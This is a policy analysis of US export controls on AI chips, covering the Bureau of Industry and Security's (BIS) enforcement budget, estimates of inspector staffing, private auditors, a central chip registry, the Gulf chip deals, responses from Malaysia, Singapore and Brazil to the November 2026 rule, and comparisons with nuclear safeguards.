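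Enforcement has grown faster. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to a House committee, BIS head Kessler put the enforcement unit at 299 posts and $122 million a year, with 25 officials abroad. A year earlier, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in 2023. In fiscal 2024, it selected about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment.

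For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would grow to 669 posts, with 65 officials abroad. The licensing side would get 38 more engineers and technical experts, but mainly to support enforcement cases.

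The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes the full $450 million for BIS, $215 million more than the bureau received in fiscal 2026. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee's version has $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*), but the committee did not release it until 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

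Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that temporary funding would run out on 11 December and that Congress would probably extend it into February or March. Temporary funding generally keeps agencies at their existing budgets, so BIS began enforcing the November 2026 rule with roughly the $235 million a year it had before.

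Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* offers some support, reporting that the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties. But this income depends on a few huge cases, such as a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment. Fines also generally go to the government as a whole, so BIS can't count on them to pay inspectors. If a tiered system persuaded buyers to keep their promises, there would also be fewer fines to collect.

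### How many inspectors a tiered system would need

Suppose the United States approved data centres abroad for larger allocations and inspected them regularly. The estimate below rests on five assumptions, and only the fourth comes from BIS's records:

- There are 500 approved sites.
- Each site gets two routine visits a year.
- A visit takes 12 inspector-days: two people for six days each, including preparation, travel and the written report.
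- Inspectors have to make 15 percent more visits because some are inconclusive. In the inspector general's Russia audit, officers could not complete 94 of 676 checks, or 14 percent.
- Each inspector has 180 days a year for this work.

The calculation is:

500 × 2 × 1.15 = 1,150 visits

1,150 × 12 = 13,800 inspector-days

13,800 ÷ 180 ≈ 77 inspectors

If BIS's 25 officials abroad stopped all their other work, they could supply 4,500 inspector-days, about a third of the total. The 65 officials in the budget request could supply 11,700, which is still too few.

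The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low case | Inspectors | High case | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sites | 100 | 15 | 1,000 | 153 |
| Routine visits per site | 1 | 38 | 4 | 153 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 4 | 26 | 20 | 128 |
| Extra visits | None | 67 | 30% | 87 |
| Days available per inspector | 200 | 69 | 120 | 115 |

The number of sites matters most and is hard to predict. BIS expected only ten applications to its 2024 data centre programme, and ten sites would need fewer than two inspectors. The government partly controls the number of sites to inspect because it decides how many chips a site can have before it needs visits.

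The length of a visit is also uncertain. If the 12 officers abroad in 2025 had done all of 2023's checks, they could have spent only about a day and a half on each. Other agents and embassy staff share the work, so the true figure is higher, but 12 inspector-days would still be long for a BIS check. Testing servers takes longer than confirming that a machine tool is in a factory.

Visiting every site at the same rate wastes effort. If BIS visited the 50 largest sites four times a year and the other 450 once every two years, it would need about 33 inspectors instead of 77. Location checks could help BIS choose which other sites to visit. Tang and Tran consulted experts who valued even rough signals for this purpose.

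Besides inspections, the checks require analysts to review reports and sites. If an analyst spends two days on each twice-yearly report and five days on an annual review of each site, 500 sites would take 4,500 days a year, or 25 full-time analysts. That is more than a tenth of the licensing unit's posts, not counting the staff needed to review new applications.

### More government staff or checks by exporters

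The Commerce Department asked for nearly $152 million to add 313 enforcement staff, or about $486,000 each. At that rate, 77 inspectors would cost about $37 million a year. If the 500 sites had 5,000 chips each, inspections would cost $15 a year per chip, and each chip costs around $25,000. Inspections are therefore cheap compared with the chips, and it is harder to persuade Congress to pay for inspectors and then to find them. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not document how it chose the number of posts to request each year.

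Government inspectors don't lose a customer when a site fails an inspection, and they can use intelligence that private companies may not see, so they would be the best choice for a few hundred high-risk visits a year. They would be wasted on confirming twice a year that a well-run data centre in Warsaw still has its chips.

Exporters can do some checks at almost no cost to the government. They know their direct customers and have the sales records, and Nvidia already requires some cloud companies to run its location software. These checks grow automatically with sales. However, an exporter that reports a good customer loses future orders, and it often depends on what the customer tells it. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially buyers' statements about themselves, and a smuggler will not disclose the real end use in one.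 The exporter's own staff may also be involved in the smuggling, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro. Exporters' checks are useful for finding problems early, but they shouldn't be the only evidence for giving a buyer a larger allocation.

### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors to inspect their chips. BIS would accredit the auditing firms and approve their inspection plans. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or create a licence exception for buyers that hire an auditor, which would also save licensing officers' time. Accounting firms, industrial testing companies, manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. No accreditation system exists for chip export auditors, although BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test H200-class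 chips bound for China.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of discovering within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. Inspectors would visit sites with more chips more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips. BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the programme and 6 to 14 people to run it, though Grunewald calls these staffing figures highly uncertain.

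The cost estimate looks low. It works out at:

$2.5 million ÷ 840 inspections ≈ $3,000 per inspection

The government estimate above comes to about $32,500 per visit. A local auditor who drives to a site and spends a day there might charge $3,000, but a team that flies in and tests servers would charge more. At $32,500 each, 840 inspections would cost about $27 million, or $27 per chip. Grunewald's figures work out to $50,000 per chip, so the audits would cost only about 0.05 percent of the purchase price.

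Before accrediting a firm, BIS would need to assess its technical skill, its owners and its other business with the companies it would inspect. A chipmaker may know better than anyone how to recognise a fake server, but it would be auditing its own customers. BIS would also have to keep checking firms after accreditation, since an auditor can replace its experienced staff with cheaper ones.

Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. An auditor that followed the plan but missed a room of dummy servers would presumably not be penalised. This is reasonable up to a point, because few firms would take the work if they had to pay for every stolen chip. But if the plan only required reading serial numbers, the auditor would have no reason to switch a server on to check that it was real. The importer should remain liable for diversion even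 after a clean audit, because otherwise it could use the auditor's mistake as a defence.

The biggest weakness is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, and evidence from factory audits suggests that this danger is real. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did, and fewer when they had audited the same factory before. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that a global clothing brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations than outside ones. People hide smuggling more carefully than workplace violations, so the results may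 not carry over exactly, but the auditor has the same incentive to keep its client.

BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to sites, rotating them and setting their fees. Importers would pay into a common fund, so an auditor couldn't lose income by reporting a problem. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from charging fees for licence applications and other authorisations, so Congress might have to change the law before BIS could run the fund itself. BIS officers could also repeat a random 5 percent of the audits. At 1,150 audit visits a year, this would require about 58 repeat visits and four inspectors.

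### A central chip registry

Inspectors, whoever employs them, need a list of where each chip should be. A central registry would record each chip's serial number, model, owner, owner's ultimate parent company, site and export authorisation. It would also show the date of the chip's last check and whether the chip was in use, under repair or scrapped.

No single company has all this information. The chipmaker would create the record, and the server builder would add which server contains the chip. Each distributor or reseller would report its sale, and the data centre would report the chip's installation and any later move. BIS already receives shipment details from American exporters through the government's export filing system. These details are not public, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could share them with accredited auditors. Sales between two foreign companies are the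 main gap, because BIS would need the sellers, and perhaps their governments, to cooperate.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes one version of the idea, which would require companies to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location in a transaction involving a foreign company or place. Companies would have to report within a month of starting the transaction. The proposal comes from a think-tank paper, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which includes draft text for the regulation.

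The threshold would spare companies from reporting every replacement part. But a seller could repeatedly move 100 chips worth $2.5 million without telling BIS. BIS could prevent this by applying the threshold to a company's total transfers over a year. Chips could also reach another country within a month, so BIS might want notice before a large transfer.

The registry would itself need protection, because thieves and foreign intelligence services could use it to find the world's most valuable chips, and companies could use it to see how much computing power their competitors have. BIS has a poor record on network security. MeriTalk reports that when Commerce's inspector general simulated attacks on BIS's networks, BIS did not notice until the testers deliberately set off alerts. BIS should fix those weaknesses before it collects the data.

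### Small buyers and the cost of waiting

Auditors' fees would be minor for most companies, but meeting a security standard can cost far more, and it costs almost as much for a small site as for a large one. Suppose certification costs $1 million. That would add 20 percent to the bill of a university buying 200 chips for $5 million, but 0.08 percent to the bill of a cloud company buying 50,000 chips for $1.25 billion. The university may buy fewer chips, or none, even though it poses little risk.

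Small buyers could avoid much of this cost by putting their chips in a data centre that has already passed its inspections. Several universities could also share one site and one audit. Exempting small buyers altogether would encourage smugglers to split their orders into small ones. Tang and Tran describe the same problem with remote access: if a customer can divide its work among ten clusters, officials may have to set the threshold for scrutiny ten times lower. Academic researchers and start-ups would then face extra identity checks and closer logging of their work.

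For a large buyer, waiting can cost much more than the checks. Take the cloud company that loses up to $240,000 in revenue for each day it waits for 5,000 chips. Suppose it spends $3 million on security to qualify for decisions that come 60 days sooner, which are worth up to $14.4 million. If it then has to wait for an inspector before it can qualify, the benefit shrinks every day:

($14.4 million − $3 million) ÷ $240,000 = 47.5 days

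With a 48-day wait, the company would have done better on its first order by skipping the security work and applying for an ordinary licence. Later orders might still justify that work, but a company that needs only one shipment would lose money on it.

The November 2026 rule makes such delays more likely because it adds licence applications from five countries and from data centres with large Chinese customers. Even if Congress approves the whole budget request, most of the new staff will investigate violations rather than decide applications. BIS could set a deadline for the first inspection and release part of the order if it misses the deadline, provided an accredited auditor has already visited the site. A buyer that had ordered 5,000 chips might get 1,000 then and the rest after the official inspection. The buyer could start earning money from its investment in security, and fewer chips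 would be at risk if the auditor had missed something.

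## Reaching agreement with importing governments

The United States has to negotiate with importing governments as well as with the companies that buy chips. A company can promise to admit inspectors, but only its government can allow foreign officials to inspect on its territory. The government also decides whether customer records may go abroad, and only its police and customs officers can search a reseller's warehouse or stop a shipment at the border. Since 2025 the United States has signed partnerships in the Gulf and imposed licence requirements on South-East Asia and Brazil.

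### What a company cannot promise

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform, or help someone perform, official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without permission. If a data centre in Zurich invited BIS to inspect it without asking the Swiss government, both the inspectors and the manager who let them in could be breaking the law.

In China, BIS arranges its checks through the Ministry of Commerce, which for years delayed many of them. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of putting a company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List because the ministry had let officials complete their checks. A host government may cooperate when its companies could lose their supplies, but this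 approach penalizes companies for delays they can't control.

European privacy law causes a similar problem for customer records. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority generally can't enforce an order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Know-your-customer files contain personal data such as directors' passports and shareholders' home addresses. An auditor from the host country could read the files there and send BIS only the findings, for example that four customers exceed the remote access threshold and none has a Chinese parent company.

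Resale is the hardest part to police from abroad. American rules cover a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur, but BIS has no police there. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Earlier that year, Singapore's foreign minister told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it would enforce multilateral ones. Its police have therefore investigated server sales as possible false declarations. A broker who diverted chips without lying to anyone might have broken American law but not Singapore's.

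| Task | What the buyer can agree to | What its government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Open the building and its records | Let foreign officials work in the country, or send its own |
| Customer records | Collect and keep them | Allow disclosure, or approve a local auditor to read them |
| Resale | Ask permission first | Make unauthorised resale an offence and investigate it |
| Staff vetting | Employ only vetted people | Provide criminal and security records |
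| Recovery | Return chips after a serious breach | Enforce the return if the buyer refuses |

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) when he visited in May 2025. The two countries planned a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. The United States signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia that November, when the Saudi crown prince visited.

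The main Gulf buyers are G42, a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi venture with government support. The US Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the approvals to 19 November 2025.

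| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips discussed | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to press reports in May 2025 | 600,000 for Humain, according to the company |
| Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for G42 | The same for Humain |
| Published security terms | The government will align its rules with American ones and prevent diversion; G42 must meet "rigorous" requirements | Humain must meet "rigorous" requirements |
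| Investment in the United States | Data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, besides a general pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years | A general pledge of $600 billion, raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025 |

The approvals were small compared with the plans. A news report carried by KFGO, an American radio station, put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion and described Humain's plan to buy 600,000. Humain's approval therefore covered about 6 percent of what it wanted:

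35,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 6 percent

G42's approval covered 35,000 GB300s, 35 percent of the 100,000 chips a year that press reports had led it to expect. A GB300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100, so the approved chips were equal in TPP to more than 105,000 H100s. That is still more than a middle-group country could have received under ordinary licences in the AI Diffusion Rule.

American companies operating in the UAE received licences first. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had obtained licences in September to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there.

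Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, welcomed the G42 decision as "another milestone in the trusted and enduring partnership" between the countries, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). To build that trust, G42 had agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding assurance agreement developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

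The public knows much less about the conditions attached to the 2025 approvals. Commerce described them as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement did not list them or specify who would inspect the sites, how often, which customers G42 and Humain may serve, or what would happen after a breach. Pietsch reported that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance, so some details may still have been undecided at the time of the announcement. An approval to buy "up to" 35,000 chips also doesn't show how many have arrived.

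The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, calls for a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf and raises the idea of publicising the requirements. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details such as guards' schedules would help thieves. But Commerce could publish the inspection schedule, the reporting dates and the security standard without that risk, so that a company in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could find out what it would have to do to get 35,000 chips.

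### Whether investment buys security

Matching investment gives the United States more data centres and an investor with money at stake in the country, but it doesn't reveal where exported chips are or who is using them. If an Emirati fund spent $10 billion on a data centre in Texas as a condition of building one in Abu Dhabi, that investment would not help anyone find a Chinese front company among G42's customers in Abu Dhabi.

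Investment could still deter a breach if the investor stood to lose it. The US government could freeze the fund's American assets, which would hurt far more than stopping the next shipment of chips. But freezing them would frighten other foreign investors, and neither government has published a term under which the UAE would forfeit its investment. Without such a term, the fund will earn rent from the data centre in Texas whether or not the security commitments for the one in Abu Dhabi are kept.

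The administration responds that the Gulf deals provide security separately. The US Commerce Department justified the approvals as promoting "continued American AI dominance and global technological leadership", and made them conditional on the security and reporting requirements. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that AI servers come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so they are hard to smuggle and an official can simply go and count them. He also warned that refusing chips to friendly countries would drive them to China.

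By this account, investment is one condition of access and inspections provide the security, which is a coherent policy if the inspections happen. Sacks was right that a full server rack is hard to smuggle, but counting racks doesn't show who is using the chips, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have already used dummy servers to fool an inspector. Outsiders can't judge how well the Gulf checks deal with either problem while the requirements remain secret.

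Matching investment also favours rich governments. The March 2026 draft would have included it in the terms for the largest installations in any country, and a sovereign wealth fund could afford it far more easily than a Malaysian cloud company. An exporting government that wanted both investment and security could negotiate the investment separately, as a trade matter, and set chip quantities by the results of inspections. Otherwise buyers may reasonably conclude that investing more in the United States will get them more chips than spending more on security.

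### Allies' objections in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in the favoured group and the other 17 in the middle one. The European Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced it. Two senior commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They wanted every member state to be able to buy American chips without limits, and pointed out that Europe and the United States already worked closely on security.

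The United States and the EU later came closer to the kind of bargain that proportional access needs. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to ease the exports once those requirements were in place. The statement was not binding and did not specify the requirements, but it linked easier access to better security for the whole EU, without ranking its members.

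### Responses to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the United States announced its AI chip rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". Malaysia would ask American officials to clarify the licensing terms and then inform all 117 of its approved data-centre projects.

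Johari was less accommodating about the accusation behind the rule, that tenants of Malaysia's data centres had traded or re-exported chips in violation of American rules. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of this and would need names and shipping manifests before it could act. "We cannot simply accuse," he added. Malaysia is nevertheless investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

Other Malaysian officials promised some of the policing that only a host government can do. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will help with the review. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the government was also preparing an advisory for data-centre operators after the United States targeted entities in the country. Tan's article also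 cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He said Malaysia would "not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold", such as similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and produce chips for their own markets.

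Anwar was talking mainly about chips that leave Malaysian factories, while the November rule controls chips that enter Malaysian data centres, so his statement doesn't settle whether Malaysia would let BIS inspect a data centre or see its customer files. It suggests that Malaysia would reject a demand to exclude Chinese companies altogether but might accept conditions on American goods.

Singapore's government said in a statement that the country does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The Straits Times reports that the prime minister called American claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong".

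Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that two ministries said they were asking affected companies about the likely impact and talking to American officials. They were also "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". That comes close to a request for proportional access, because Singapore wants a way for its companies to earn better terms. The November rule gives them no way to do so except by applying for licences.

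According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the American server builder Super Micro. Malaysia and Singapore were both asking Washington for evidence while Washington threatened countries that "tolerate evasion". American investigators may have good reasons to protect a criminal case, but a host government needs to know which warehouse to search.

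Indonesia and Thailand face the same licence requirement as their neighbours. So does Brazil, where President Lula's government began by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil's software industry objected more openly. The trade association ABES warned of higher costs, obstacles to investment and unequal treatment of Brazilian and American companies, and urged the government and industry to approach American officials together, according to Lucas's *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (2026).

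Brazilian commentators also asked why their country was on the list. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing was preventive. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction at the north-eastern port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. This is a guess, but it is plausible because ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, is the kind of customer the rule is meant to restrict. If it is right, a condition on that one site would have addressed the concern without affecting Brazilian universities.

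### The main difficulties and possible replies

Queiroz describes a contradiction in Brazil's policy, which seeks domestic AI capacity but depends on chips whose sale another government can restrict. The science ministry plans a supercomputer costing about 1 billion reais, which may need thousands of advanced chips. Even with the money and a supplier, the ministry could have to wait for an American licence. The licensing rule can also limit which customers a data centre in Brazil may serve.

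An exporting government can reply that it is entitled to set conditions on its own goods and that no one has to buy them. That argument has some merit, but it will not persuade a Brazilian minister to welcome inspectors. Joint inspections might, because the checks would look more like an agreement between states if Brazilian officials led the visits, saw every result before it left the country and could challenge a finding. BIS would have less control over the timing, so it might insist on choosing the sites and dates itself.

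Foreign governments worry that a location check could also serve as a back door. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. A friendly country's defence ministry might ask the same question, even without China's rivalry with the United States or its interest in promoting its own chips. The exporter could publish the location software and let the host's engineers test it. The host could also run its own landmark servers and send the signed results to BIS, so that no chip had to contact an American computer directly. BIS would then need a way to detect falsified results, such as occasional visits.

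**Unequal treatment.** BIS exempts American-owned companies in exchange for monthly reports that, as Queiroz explains, list the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and the parties involved. A Brazilian company could provide the same reports, and BIS could exempt it in return for them and an outside audit. The remaining difference is that American courts have less power over the Brazilian company. If Brazil agreed to enforce penalties against the company, that could reduce the difference, though probably not remove it.

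**Credibility.** Before a government passes new laws and hires inspectors to qualify for better access, it needs to believe the terms will last. BIS has changed course so often since January 2025 that foreign governments have reason to doubt that they will. Their officials may also wonder who decides the terms. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

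Uncertainty about export rules can hold up investment before a rule exists. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that three days before Washington announced the November rule, bankers said about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stopped. To reduce that uncertainty, the United States could promise a notice period for changes and let buyers that had met the old terms keep their access for a fixed time. Washington would still want an exception for emergencies, and the host government would want "emergency" defined narrowly.

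**Chinese suppliers.** In August 2026 Brazil was expected to spend 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese (Jornal de Brasília, *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*, 2026). The plan came three months before the November rule, so the rule didn't cause it. But a country with a Chinese machine on order can more easily refuse an American condition. Washington could require buyers of its chips to use no Chinese equipment, a condition G42 accepted, but some buyers would choose the Chinese equipment instead. Washington would probably do better to ask that the two machines have separate networks and staff, and to deliver the American one on time.

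### Pax Silica and common rules

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration at the start. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The members agreed to build trusted supply chains together and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement that sets no chip quantities and gives no inspection rights.

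Joining the coalition has not guaranteed good access to chips. Singapore signed in December 2025 and was on the list of five risky countries eleven months later. The UAE, which signed after Singapore, is not on that list. There may be sound reasons for the difference, but other governments will notice that membership did not exempt Singapore from the licence requirement.

Pax Silica could still be a place to agree on common rules, because several members make things that AI chips need. South Korean companies make much of the world's advanced memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have to take part, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. At present these countries mostly follow American rules because the United States claims control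 over foreign products made with its technology.

Common rules would answer several of the objections above. Singapore has said it will enforce multilateral controls, so its police could pursue a diverter directly instead of having to look for a false declaration. A data centre could pass one inspection that every supplier accepted. A new American president would find it harder to abandon terms that six other governments had also adopted, and a buyer that lost access could not turn to a more lenient producer within the group.

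Agreement would be slow, however. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum for controls on dual-use technology, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it is unlikely to adopt rules aimed at Russia's partners. A smaller group of producing countries could move faster, but its members compete, and each would want the rules to restrict the others' exports more than its own. China would stay outside, so common rules would raise the value of access only while Chinese chips remained a poor substitute.

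### Lessons from nuclear trade

Countries that export nuclear technology have made supply depend on inspection for decades. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must have an agreement for civil nuclear cooperation with a country before American companies can export reactors or fuel to it. The law requires a country without nuclear weapons to accept, among other terms:

- inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it
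- a guarantee that it will not use what it receives for weapons
- adequate physical protection
- American consent before it transfers supplied items to anyone else, or enriches or reprocesses supplied material
- an American right to demand the items back if it tests a nuclear device or ends its agreement with the IAEA

Congress reviews each nuclear cooperation agreement, and exporters still need licences for individual shipments. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, which the law did not require. In return it got a promise that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons would receive better terms. A similar clause could reassure a government that accepts strict inspections of its data centres but fears that its neighbour will get the same chips under weaker inspections.

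The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme even though Iraq had a safeguards agreement. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in buildings the inspectors didn't visit, including some at Tuwaitha. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

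The IAEA concluded that it had to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing agreements with the agency. It requires them to declare much more, including their nuclear trade and research, and lets inspectors visit places without declared nuclear material. Inspectors can normally enter with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs and test them for traces of uranium or plutonium. The main exporting countries had tightened their own rules in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply only countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

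An agreement with a host government about AI chips should let inspectors visit undeclared sites to follow up credible evidence, and give them import records and electricity data to help find those sites. Only the government can agree to this, because a company can give inspectors access only to its own sites.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. The world has a little over 400 working power reactors, mostly controlled by governments or large utilities, while AI chips number in the millions and are owned by thousands of private companies. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no one can set a similar threshold for chips, because a developer can make up for having fewer chips with more time or better algorithms. Inspectors can also take swabs that reveal uranium after it has been removed, but they have no similar way to detect that a server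 was once at a site.

Nuclear material also stays dangerous for far longer than AI chips do. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a slow inspection system can still be useful, but an advanced chip may be outdated within five years. If two governments take three years to negotiate an agreement, they should write it in terms of computing power and inspection rights, because any chip model they name will probably be out of date by the time they sign.

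Reactor exporters have another advantage because many of their customers must refuel every 18 to 24 months and depend on a few suppliers. A data centre can run its chips for years without buying anything more from the country that sold them. Nearly every country has also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections. No treaty requires anyone to let inspectors into a data centre, so each government will have to decide whether getting the chips is worth allowing inspections.
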